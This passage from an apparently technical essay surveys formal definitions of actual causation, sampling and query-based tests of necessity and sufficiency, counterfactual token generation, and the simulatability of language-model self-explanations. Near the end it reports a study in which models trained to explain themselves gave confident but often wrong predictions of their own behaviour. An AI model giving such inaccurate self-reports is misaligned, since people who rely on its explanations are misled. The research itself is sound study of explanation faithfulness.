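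The verdicts also depend on how much of the mechanism we include in the causal model. Suppose the fire has three possible mechanisms, lightning only, match only, and both, each with its own variable. Lightning is then a cause by itself even under the modified definition, because if we hold the first two mechanisms at "did not operate" and remove the lightning, the fire does not occur. Halpern considers this a strength, because someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the fire came about. But "the threat caused the flag" can therefore change from false to true when we describe the same moderation model in more detail.

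### Sufficient causes and explanations

An actual cause need not be reliable. The match caused the fire that needed both, but it would have done nothing without the lightning. In the 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Halpern defines a sufficient cause by adding a guarantee. A set of events is a sufficient cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets four conditions:

- SC1: The events and the outcome all occurred.
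- SC2: At least one of the events is an actual cause of the outcome or part of one.
- SC3: Making the events occur brings about the outcome in every context.
- SC4: No smaller part of the set meets the other three conditions.

Billy's throw meets SC3 because the bottle shatters whenever he throws, whether his rock or Suzy's breaks it. But his throw is not part of any actual cause, so it fails SC2 and is not a sufficient cause.

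Applied to the forest fire, the two definitions give opposite groupings.

| | Either was enough | Both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual causes (modified definition) | Lightning and match jointly | Lightning, and separately the match |
| Sufficient causes | Lightning, and separately the match | Lightning and match jointly |

SC3 is very demanding because it covers every context the causal model allows. Halpern's definition of explanation relaxes it by considering only a chosen set of contexts, usually those the person asking thinks possible. In every context in the set where the cited events and the outcome both occur, at least one of the events must be an actual cause of the outcome or part of one. Making the events occur must bring about the outcome in every context in the set. The explanation must cite no more events than it needs, and the events and the outcome must occur together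 in at least one context in the set.

Suppose the fire needed both lightning and a match. Someone who knows about neither needs an explanation that cites both. A ranger who saw the lightning considers only contexts in which it struck, so "the arsonist dropped a match" is a full explanation for the ranger. Halpern would call that explanation trivial, though, because the ranger could have inferred the match from the lightning, the fire and how such fires start. If either the lightning or the match had been enough and the ranger knew about neither, the match would be a nontrivial explanation, because lightning alone might have started the fire.

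This comes close to what we want from a self-explanation, which should cite a factor that actually helped cause the answer and that guarantees it across the inputs the reader considers possible. Under the "threat and insult" rule, "flagged because of the threat" can explain the flag to someone who already knows about the insult, but not to someone who doesn't.

### Switches and normality

An engineer flips a railway switch, so an approaching train takes the right-hand track rather than the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. Flipping the switch hardly seems to have caused the arrival.

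Something similar could happen in an AI system that sends French messages to one classifier and all other messages to another. If both classifiers would have flagged a certain message, did its language cause the flag?

Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, whether flipping the switch caused the train's arrival depends on the variables in the model. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause under any of the three versions. If two variables record whether each track is blocked, it is a cause under the original and updated versions, because we can suppose that the left track is blocked. If two variables instead record whether the train travels on each track, it is a cause under all three versions. We hold "travels on the left" at its actual value of "no" and set the switch to the left, so the train travels on neither track and never arrives.

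This witness blocks the alternative route, which is also how the test identified Suzy's throw as a cause. To separate the two cases, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed adding a normality condition. They rank possible situations by how normal they are, and a witness counts only if the hypothetical situation it creates is at least as normal as the actual one. A train that takes neither track although the switch points left is much less normal than what happened, so this witness doesn't count.

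Normality also corrects the result in a case where a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three versions. But the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote, so normality excludes the hypothetical in which the coffee contains only the poison.

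But the equations don't contain a ranking of normality, so someone has to supply one, and people may disagree about it. The witness for Suzy is also a little abnormal, because it requires an accurate throw to miss an intact bottle. Normality doesn't help when both tracks are blocked. Under the older definitions, flipping the switch is then a cause of the train not arriving, because we can imagine the left track open. The ranking doesn't exclude this possibility, because an open track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition avoids the problem without using normality.

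### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Sander Beckers instead builds on a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright. An event passes the test if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning that the event and some other actual facts together guarantee the outcome, but those facts would not guarantee it without the event. When intermediate steps connect the event to the outcome, each step must pass the test for the next one.

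Suzy's throw passes the test because it guarantees that her rock hits the bottle, and the hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. Billy's throw fails because his rock never hits. In the version of the forest fire where either the lightning or the match is enough, both pass because each guarantees the fire on its own.

In 2018 Beckers and Joost Vennekens added a second condition, that some alternative to the event would not have produced the outcome in this sense. This excludes switches, because the other position would have produced the outcome through the other route. But it also excludes Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would have allowed Billy's rock to hit, and so would have been a step in a chain that produced the shattering.

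Beckers weakened the condition in 2021. The alternative now only has to fail to produce the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Suzy's rock hits the bottle and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it along a different path, so her throw counts as a cause again. Unfortunately, the two positions of a switch also produce the outcome along different paths, so switches count as causes again too.

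### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, set out to get both cases right. They distinguish dependence, which is whether the outcome would change if the cause changed, from production, which is whether the cause's influence reaches the outcome through a chain of intermediate steps. Their definition has three conditions:

- C1 (dependence): Changing the event and setting some witness variables changes the outcome, and no smaller selection of these variables could do so. The witness variables can take values they did not actually have, but changing the event must not affect them.
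- C2 (production): There is a path from the event to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- C3 (asymmetry): If the event had taken the alternative value, that value would not have met C1 and C2.

In one example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light is on whenever either circuit is active. Changing the switch affects both circuits, so neither can be a witness. The light stays on after the change, so C1 fails and the switch is not a cause.

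Billy's throw can be a witness for Suzy's throw because he throws whether or not she does, but *BH* cannot, because his rock hits if she doesn't throw. The bottle stays intact only if neither throws. Suzy's rock hitting the bottle is the intermediate step, and it is itself a cause. C3 holds because, if Suzy had not thrown, making her throw would have shattered the bottle whatever Billy did, so the shattering would not have depended on her not throwing. Her throw is therefore a cause.

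If we suppose that Suzy's rock does not hit, the outcome depends on Billy's throw. But if Billy then doesn't throw, his rock doesn't hit, and it didn't actually hit either. C2 fails because this intermediate step does not change.

| Definition | Suzy's throw | Switch with a variable for each route | Match, when lightning was also enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause |
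| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Beckers (2021) | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Productive actual causation | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

Lee and Bareinboim believe theirs is the first definition to give the expected verdict in all these cases using only a structural causal model. But the expected verdicts are intuitions about a handful of stories. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and suggests judging definitions by their usefulness. Someone debugging the system with two classifiers might well want to know that the message's language decided which classifier produced the flag.

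Lee and Bareinboim also say that we cannot distinguish preemption from a switch without the intermediate variables. In such a model, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws, or if Billy throws and she doesn't. Because Billy does throw, they reduce this to "Suzy throws or she doesn't", which is always true, and conclude that her throw is not a cause. That reduction works only if Billy's throw is a fixed background fact. If it is a variable, the rule is equivalent to "Suzy throws or Billy throws", and by their own definition both throws are causes, as in the forest fire.

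We can also distinguish the cases by describing the outcome in more detail. In another of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, two clients each send a file to a server. If the server keeps only the first file, only the first client is a cause of what it stores. If the second file overwrites the first, only the second client is a cause, and if the server merges the files, both are. But under all three policies, both clients are causes of the server not being empty. Similarly, the causes of a language model's refusal may differ from the causes of its exact wording.

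### Degrees of responsibility and the cost of the search

All these definitions give a yes or no answer, although we might want to say that one of two voters bears more responsibility than one of twenty. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If the fire needed both the lightning and the match, *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If either was enough, we have to remove one before the other makes a difference, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the election that A won by 17 votes to 2, seven other A voters would have to switch to B before a given vote for A was decisive, so each vote for A has a responsibility of 1/8. In an experiment published in 2010, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado found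 that this account predicted how people assign responsibility better than competing theories did.

The formula would be useful for explanations that cite one of many redundant reasons. If a message contained ten insults and any one alone would have got it flagged, each has a responsibility of only 1/10. But *k* is the number of changes, regardless of how likely they are.

Finding a witness can also take a lot of computation. The simplest method is to try every set of other variables, and 30 variables have more than a billion sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so we can check a proposed witness quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every causal model. The problem belongs to harder complexity classes under the original and updated definitions, whose sufficiency condition must hold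 across many combinations of variables.

Using the structure of the causal model can make actual causes faster to find. Lee and Bareinboim tested their algorithm on random causal models with up to 20 variables. When each variable had at most three direct causes, the median time for 20 variables was under a second. Programs for the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and for both of Beckers's definitions exceeded the ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The algorithm's advantage shrank as the number of direct causes grew, which is a problem for applying it to neural networks, where one unit can have thousands.

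### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with sampling. The Halpern-Pearl definitions require at least one witness that reveals the dependence. Their measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), is based on how often a randomly chosen witness reveals it. The procedure repeats these steps many times:

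1. Draw values for the causal model's random inputs.
2. Draw a set of candidate causes that includes the factor of interest, and a set of other variables to act as the witness.
3. Run the model with the candidates and the witness at their actual values.
4. Run it again with the same random inputs and witness, but with the candidates changed.
5. Score the two runs.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score can be 1 if the first run reproduces the actual outcome and the second changes it, and 0 otherwise. The first condition resembles a test of sufficiency, and the second resembles a test of necessity. PCI is essentially the average score. The user chooses the scoring rule and how to draw the sets and the alternative values.

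Urbaniak and colleagues apply this to an old puzzle about a desert traveler with two enemies. One poisons the water in the traveler's canteen, and the other, unaware of this, shoots a hole in it. Suppose the traveler drank some of the poisoned water before it ran out and died of the poison. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the poisoner's act is a cause of the death and the shooter's is not.

To compute PCI, we take one enemy as the candidate cause and let the other act or not with equal probability. The witness can include either of two variables: whether the poison killed the traveler (it did) and whether thirst did (it didn't). The table gives the average score for each possible witness.

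| Witness | Weight | Score for the poisoner | Score for the shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Death by poison | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| No death by thirst | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The Halpern-Pearl definition needs the witness "no death by thirst", which blocks the backup route and so gives the poisoner the full score. But this witness has a weight of only 1/6, and the others lower the overall score. Urbaniak and colleagues also give 1/3 for the poisoner, but they give 5/24 for the shooter because they draw the poisoner's action separately for the two runs, whereas their definition uses the same draw for both. The poisoner ranks higher than the shooter either way.

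The shooter's score comes entirely from imagined cases in which the poisoner did nothing. Urbaniak and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the shooter should not be completely blameless. But the score includes what might have killed the traveler under other circumstances, so a positive average does not show that a factor was an actual cause of this death. Urbaniak and colleagues do prove a closer correspondence between the score and actual causation for fixed random inputs under certain conditions.

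They tested PCI on an artificial model that combined necessary, overdetermining, preempted and irrelevant factors. Of the twelve checks they considered, they list ten, and PCI passed all of those. For example, it gave a preempted factor a score close to that of an irrelevant one. They report the other two separately as diagnostics, and neither cleared the threshold for statistical noise. One of these tested whether the preempted factor's score rose when its route was no longer blocked. It did, but not by enough to rule out chance.

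In a speed test on a scaled-up version of the rock-throwing problem, an exhaustive search for actual causes handled up to about 17 variables with an hour of computing time on inexpensive hardware, while PCI handled up to between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. PCI's rate of correct attributions stayed above 0.85 up to about 60 variables according to one passage of the paper and 89 according to another.

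PCI also gives graded answers for models that are hard to analyze with yes-or-no definitions. In a simulated epidemic where the but-for test could not distinguish lockdown from masking, PCI assigned lockdown about twice as much responsibility for infections exceeding a limit. Lockdown scored higher in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. Urbaniak and colleagues also ran PCI on a deployed system that estimates property values, but nobody knows the correct attributions for that system, so this shows only that the method is feasible at that scale.

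The main risk of averaging is missing a rare witness. Suppose there are 20 possible witness variables and only one set of them reveals the dependence. If every set is equally likely, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. Even if they do, the average will be almost zero. The rock-throwing benchmark was easier because a small witness was enough and adding variables to it never spoiled it. If holding one variable fixed reveals the dependence and holding others fixed does no harm, half of all sets will work.

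The score also depends on how many variables we list. In a variant of the desert puzzle, Urbaniak and colleagues make the poison kill only one time in ten and add a variable for whether it was fatal. The poisoner's score falls from 1/3 to 5/24 because the extra variable gives the revealing witness a smaller share of the weight. They present the drop as the right response to a less reliable poison, but the one-in-ten chance never enters the calculation, since forensic evidence establishes that the poison was fatal. The score would fall by the same amount for a poison that always kills. Someone who applied PCI to a neural network could therefore change a factor's score just by dividing the same computation into more steps.

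## What repeated queries can settle

The definitions of an actual cause rely on steps inside the model, which a black-box query does not reveal. But anyone who can query a model once can usually query it many times, and repeated queries are enough to settle many claims about necessity and sufficiency. The number of queries needed depends on the form of the claim and on whether the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

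### When the same prompt always gets the same answer

If the model is deterministic, one query decides a but-for claim about one stated change. To test "had the patient been seventy, I would have answered yes", we change the age to seventy and read the answer. Running the prompt again would give the same answer. We can prove the broader claim that the answer depended on age by finding one age that changes the answer, but to disprove it we would have to try every age in the range.

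A sufficiency claim is the other way round, since one exception refutes it but only a complete search proves it. Suppose a record contains 18 yes/no factors and the explanation says three of them are enough to fix the answer. The other 15 factors can take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Even if 32,767 of them leave the answer unchanged, the last one could still change it. With three possible values for each uncited factor, there would be more than 14 million combinations.

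A random sample needs far fewer queries. Suppose we keep the three cited factors, fill in the others at random 300 times and never see the answer change. If 1% of all combinations changed the answer, we would miss them all only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no trial changes the answer, the limit is three divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 such trials would lower it to 0.1%. The calculation is the same whether the record has 18 factors or 1,800.

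The sample can still miss rare exceptions, though. If the failure rate is just under 1%, about 325 of the 32,768 combinations change the answer. If the answer changes only when ten particular factors are all present, 300 random trials will miss this about three times out of four. That may not matter for ordinary inputs, but it matters if someone is deliberately looking for the exception. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the distribution from which we drew the combinations.

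*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) studies how to find sufficient sets when some exceptions are acceptable. Allowing exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. For some models, fixing one factor keeps the answer the same 99% of the time, but the only set that works without exception is the entire input. The paper's algorithm starts with no factors and repeatedly adds the one that most stabilizes the answer when the rest of the input changes at random. It then checks the finished set on random completions, as we did above.

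The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the method needs no assumptions about how the model works. Its guarantee covers most inputs rather than all, and it assumes that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which fits language poorly because most random combinations of words are nonsense.

### Searching for explanations and auditing them

Exact answers take far fewer queries when each factor can push the model's output in only one direction. In such a moderation rule, threats and insults can only make a flag more likely. To check that a threat is enough, we can send a message with a threat and none of the other factors. If the model flags that message, it will flag every message with a threat, so one query replaces the 32,768 needed to test every combination of the other factors. This shortcut fails if a phrase like "just kidding" can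 prevent a flag.

A classic algorithm by Dana Angluin uses the same idea to find a sufficient set. It starts with all the factors that favor the answer and removes them one by one, putting a factor back if the answer changes without it. A factor needed in a larger set is still needed after other factors are removed, so the algorithm tests each factor only once. For 18 factors, that takes at most 18 queries.

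*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of queries needed to find a sufficient set when there are *n* factors and every answer the model gives has a sufficient set of at most *k* of them. If factors push in only one direction, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of *k*⁸ log *n* queries. Since *k*⁸ is 6,561 even for *k* = 3, this algorithm needs fewer queries than Angluin's only when *n* is enormous. If factors can push in either direction, any algorithm needs at least on the order of 2ᵏ queries, which is about a million for *k* = 20. Both figures assume that every answer has a small sufficient set, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

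Similar limits apply to finding the smallest edit that changes an answer. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) gives a method for models in which each factor pushes the answer in only one direction. The method looks for edits to one factor, then two, and so on until it finds some that work. The number of queries grows slowly with the number of factors but exponentially with the size of the edit.

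Access to the model's internals does not remove these difficulties. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a 2020 proof that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, whose internals are easy to read, and harder still for a neural network.

The results so far assume that testers choose their own inputs, which rejected job applicants who pool their decisions and explanations cannot do. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes this situation. It treats an explanation as a simple rule, such as "applicants like you are rejected", that is supposed to match the model within some region of inputs. The auditor receives randomly drawn cases, each with the model's decision and explanation, and estimates how many explanations are too inaccurate within their own regions.

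The number of cases an auditor needs has been proven to be roughly inversely proportional to the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region an explanation covers. The auditor can check an explanation only against other cases that it covers. If it covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about a million applicants to find another that it covers.

Regions this small are common when the inputs have many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model has one output on the middle sphere and another on the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either differs from the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than a billionth of the data.

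Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their cases can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. For a language model, being able to write new prompts already helps a lot, because a tester can create cases inside the region instead of waiting for them. But the tester has to know where the region ends, and it is unclear from "Flagged because of the threat" whether the region includes news reports that quote threats.

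### When answers vary from run to run

At temperatures above zero, a single run is not enough to settle a but-for claim. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs when a factor is in the prompt and in 30% of runs when it is not. We can measure both rates as precisely as we like by adding runs. With 1,000 runs of each prompt, the 95% margins of error are about 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points.

The difference between the rates, 0.5, is the factor's average effect. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is a different quantity:

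PNS = *P*(*Y*ₓ = *y*, *Y*ₓ′ = *y*′)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that a run would produce "yes" with the factor and "no" without it. Each run either has the factor or lacks it, so we never observe both outcomes for the same run. We can run the prompt with the factor and then without it, but the sampler draws new random numbers for the second run. Under Pearl's definition, the second answer therefore does not tell us what the first run would have produced without the factor.

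We can still work out which values are possible. In another paper whose title begins *Probabilities of Causation*, Li and Pearl divide cases into four types by how they would respond with and without the cause. In our example, some runs would give "yes" either way, some only with the factor, some only without it, and some never. If *a* is the share that would give "yes" either way, then PNS is 0.8 − *a*, because 0.8 of all runs give "yes" with the factor.

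The runs that give "yes" without the factor make up 0.3 of the total, so *a* cannot exceed 0.3. It also cannot be less than 0.1, because two groups that make up 0.8 and 0.3 of the total must overlap by at least that much. PNS therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows both extremes and the case in which the two outcomes are independent.

| | Lowest PNS | Independent outcomes | Highest PNS |
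|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" either way | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| "Yes" only with the factor (PNS) | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| "Yes" only without the factor | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| "No" either way | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| PN | 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| PS | 0.714 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three columns predict exactly the same answer rates for both prompts, so no number of queries can tell them apart.

PN, the probability that this "yes" needed the factor, is PNS divided by 0.8, the share of runs that give "yes" with the factor. PS, the probability that adding the factor would have turned a "no" into a "yes", is PNS divided by 0.7, the share that give "no" without it. Tian and Pearl derive the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation*. If *p* is the rate of "yes" with the factor and *q* is the rate without it:

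max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ PNS ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)

Dividing all three parts by *p* gives the limits for PN, and dividing them by 1 − *q* gives those for PS. The limits are valid if nothing influences both the factor and the answer, which is true here because the tester decides which prompt to send. Tian and Pearl prove that the limits cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

In medicine, researchers can sometimes narrow the interval by also observing what people choose for themselves. In an invented vaccine trial, Li and Pearl start with 53% of vaccinated and 48% of unvaccinated people escaping a virus. The share who escape it only because of the vaccine could then be anywhere from 5% to 52%. Data on people who chose whether to get vaccinated narrow the range to between 33% and 41%, because those choices are related to how people would respond. Logs of ordinary users' prompts can't narrow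 the range for a language model. They would show the same two rates, because the words in a prompt are unrelated to the random numbers the sampler will draw.

A wide interval can still settle a useful question. In our example, PN is at least 0.625, so the factor was more likely than not necessary for a given "yes". Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before holding someone responsible. Without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a PN above one half. Here the factor multiplies the rate of "yes" by 2.67.

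The interval for PNS is as wide as the smallest of *p*, 1 − *p*, *q* and 1 − *q*. If the model outputs "yes" 99% of the time with the factor and 2% without it, PNS is between 0.97 and 0.98. If both rates are 50%, PNS can be anything from 0 to 0.5 and PN anything from 0 to 1. Equal rates therefore do not prove that the factor made no difference to individual runs, because it might have changed as many answers from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no".

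### Monotonicity

The uncertainty disappears if we assume that the answer is monotonic in the factor, that is, that adding the factor never turns a "yes" into a "no". Epidemiologists call the equivalent assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease.

To see why this yields a single value, subtract the rate without the factor from the rate with it. Runs that give "yes" either way appear in both rates and cancel out. What remains is the share that give "yes" only with the factor minus the share that give "yes" only without it:

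PNS − (share with "yes" only without the factor) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

Monotonicity sets the second share to zero, so PNS is exactly 0.5, the lower end of its interval. PN and PS are fixed multiples of PNS, so they are also at the lower ends of their intervals, 0.625 and 0.714.

Queries can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If adding the factor lowers the rate of "yes", monotonicity is false. If the rate goes up, a minority of runs may still have changed in the other direction, which is plausible when a model reasons before it answers. For example, a long career gap might make a model reject most applicants, but in some runs the reasoning might treat the gap as a sign of determination.

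*WorldKernel* (2026) shows how easy it is to overlook the assumption. The paper constructs two causal models in which a treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.7. PN is 0.286 in the first model, which is monotonic, and 0.5 in the second, where the outcomes with and without treatment are independent. Given the full tables of observations and experiments, Claude answered 0.40 five times in a row. The paper describes this as the estimate for independent outcomes, although its own independent model has a PN of 0.5. The tables are consistent with any PN from 0.286 to 0.714, so they don't justify a single number.

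### Reusing the random numbers or drawing new ones

The interval leaves open what a model "would have answered" in a particular run. Where PN falls within it depends on whether a counterfactual should keep the random numbers the sampler used in the actual run.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) generate a counterfactual by changing the text and running the language model again with the same random numbers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and a sampler picks one. Their sampler draws a random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the network gave it.

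In their illustration, a model says that its favorite color is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue with new random numbers, it might thank the user for asking. If we reuse the original random numbers, it continues, "It is the color of lavender." Only the part of the sentence that depends on the color changes.

To reuse the same random numbers on two inputs, the system has to record the state of its random number generator at every step. Restarting from the same seed is not enough if the inputs differ in length, because the random numbers would no longer line up with the same positions in the text. Ordinary language models don't record these states.

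Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, work backwards from a text to random numbers that could have produced it, so they need no record of the original numbers. They do need the network's scores for each token. They use the method to see how altering the model's internals would have changed a given sentence. Alterations aimed at gender also changed unrelated parts of the text.

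If the whole answer in our example is a single "yes" or "no", comparing the two totals amounts to comparing one random number with a cutoff. We can rescale that number so that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model then answers "yes" if the number is below 0.8 with the factor, or below 0.3 without it. Once we have seen a "yes" with the factor, we know that the number was below 0.8. If we reuse that number without the factor, the answer is "no" when the number is between 0.3 and 0.8, so PN = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

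This is the value under monotonicity, because no random number produces "yes" only when the factor is absent. The sampler guarantees monotonicity for a choice between two tokens, but not for an answer that follows a page of sampled reasoning, where changing one word can change all the text after it.

The result depends on the sampler. Another sampler could output "yes" without the factor whenever the random number is above 0.7. The rate would still be 30%, but PN would be 0.875. Both teams acknowledge that samplers with identical output probabilities can imply different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by noting that psychology and economics have long modeled a decision as a score plus random noise. If a language model chooses this way, only Gumbel noise reproduces its probabilities.

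Chatzi and colleagues emphasize a property called counterfactual stability. If a change to the prompt raises the original token's probability relative to an alternative's, the model does not switch to that alternative. For example, if the model picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it must still pick A when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, the method always raises the counterfactual probability of the observed token. In our example, the probability of a "yes" without the factor is normally 0.3, but it rises to 0.375 after we have seen a "yes" with the factor.

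Beckers would instead remove the factor and rerun the prompt with new random numbers, which requires only queries. Without the factor, the answer is "no" 70% of the time, whatever happened before, so PN is 0.7, as in the independent column of the table.

The argument treats a language model as truly random, although a computer only imitates randomness. Beckers proves that if each token is a true random draw, a general theory of counterfactuals for such systems supports answering questions about a changed prompt by running it. An observed outcome is informative only about the same circumstances. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt means that each token comes from circumstances that never occurred in the actual run.

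Computers generate pseudorandom numbers by a deterministic calculation, which may depend on the time or date. If we take that dependence literally, what the model would have said to a different prompt could change with the day on which we imagine asking, which is irrelevant to people who want to know why a model gave an answer.

Beckers also objects that Gumbel noise adds more than stability. In one example, the original prompt gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model picks B. The new prompt gives A 0.4, B zero and C 0.6. The Gumbel method changes the probabilities of A and C to 0.35 and 0.65, although the model's choice of B seems to give no reason to shift probability from A to C. Anyone who wants stability can instead exclude the answers it forbids and keep the relative probabilities of the others. This needs only the model's output probabilities, which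 repeated queries can estimate when there are few possible answers.

Beckers thinks stability is a disadvantage for counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation is meant to find a small change to the prompt that produces a different answer, and a method that favors the original answer makes those changes harder to find.

Fresh sampling, however, can give a nonzero PN to a word that has no effect. Suppose the model says "yes" 80% of the time both before and after we change such a word. A new run has a 20% chance of giving "no", so the word gets a PN of 0.2. Reusing the random numbers gives it 0, which seems right. Testers who use fresh sampling should therefore also run the original prompt repeatedly and compare a PN of, say, 0.7 with the 20% of those runs that give "no".

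Fresh sampling also assumes that nothing hidden carries over from the actual run. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) allows for hidden circumstances by treating the outcomes as independent within each possible state of the world and then averaging over those states. For example, a provider might send each request to one of two versions of a model, chosen at random with equal probability. The first says "yes" 90% of the time with the factor and 50% without it, and the second 70% and 10%. The overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.3. But a "yes" makes it more likely that the first version answered. If the same version that gave the "yes" would also have answered without the factor, PN is 0.675 rather than 0.7. A user who sees only the answers cannot know whether to make this correction.

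The two sides agree on everything a query can measure. Both accept the rates of 0.8 and 0.3, and both of their values for PN lie within Tian and Pearl's interval. The self-explanation "without this factor I would probably have said no" is correct on either view, and changing "probably" to "certainly" makes it wrong on either view. The choice between the views matters for claims between these two in strength, and for anyone who wants to know what one particular run would have produced.

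### Predicting answers to nearby inputs

Another use of repeated queries is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers, without first deciding which causal claim it makes. Researchers call this property simulatability. Mayne and colleagues' experiment, in which five models guessed how another would answer a related case, is a test of this kind. Mayne and colleagues score it with the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

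NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3, so the explanation removed 30% of their errors. A gain of 1 means that observers guessed correctly every time with the explanation, and a negative gain means that they made more errors with it than without it.

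The researchers used 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, employee turnover and moral dilemmas. The inputs in each pair differed in at most two features. For most of the datasets, both inputs came from real records, which avoids the unnatural text that artificial edits can produce. The models' NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to an increase of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in the observers' accuracy. NSG varied even more by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

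Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always answer consistently. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate the best gain any observer could achieve. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3 32B, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

A positive gain is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because most of the gain remained when explanations from other models replaced a model's own. It fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, the largest drop, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually suggest heart disease. Only the small remainder is evidence that a model's explanation reveals something specific to that model.

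Mayne and colleagues' result may not extend to other kinds of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of model behavior in more open-ended situations. Explanations from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B did not help any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific predictions about their own behavior that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the choice of tasks may explain why the two results differ.

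The gain also depends on the observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, used both people and language models as observers. It points out that a gain near zero may only mean that observers were already guessing well without the explanation. A true explanation can produce no gain if it tells observers what they would have assumed anyway.

A high gain supports the claim that the explanation carries information about how the model answers similar inputs. It doesn't establish that the cited factor was necessary or sufficient for the original answer. Suppose a model relies on a patient's age but cites chest pain, and older patients in the data have chest pain more often. An observer who believes the explanation will often predict the model's answers correctly, because the two factors often change together. Only an edit that changes one factor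 but not the other would expose the mistake.

An observer's wrong guess is also ambiguous. If two features differ between the inputs, we don't know which of them the explanation misdescribed. The observer may also have read more into the explanation than it claimed, for example by taking a sufficient factor to be necessary.

Mayne and colleagues warn that a positive NSG does not make every explanation reliable, because the score is an average. The score also cannot identify the actual cause of an answer, since it depends only on the model's outputs.

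## Why identical behaviour can hide different causes

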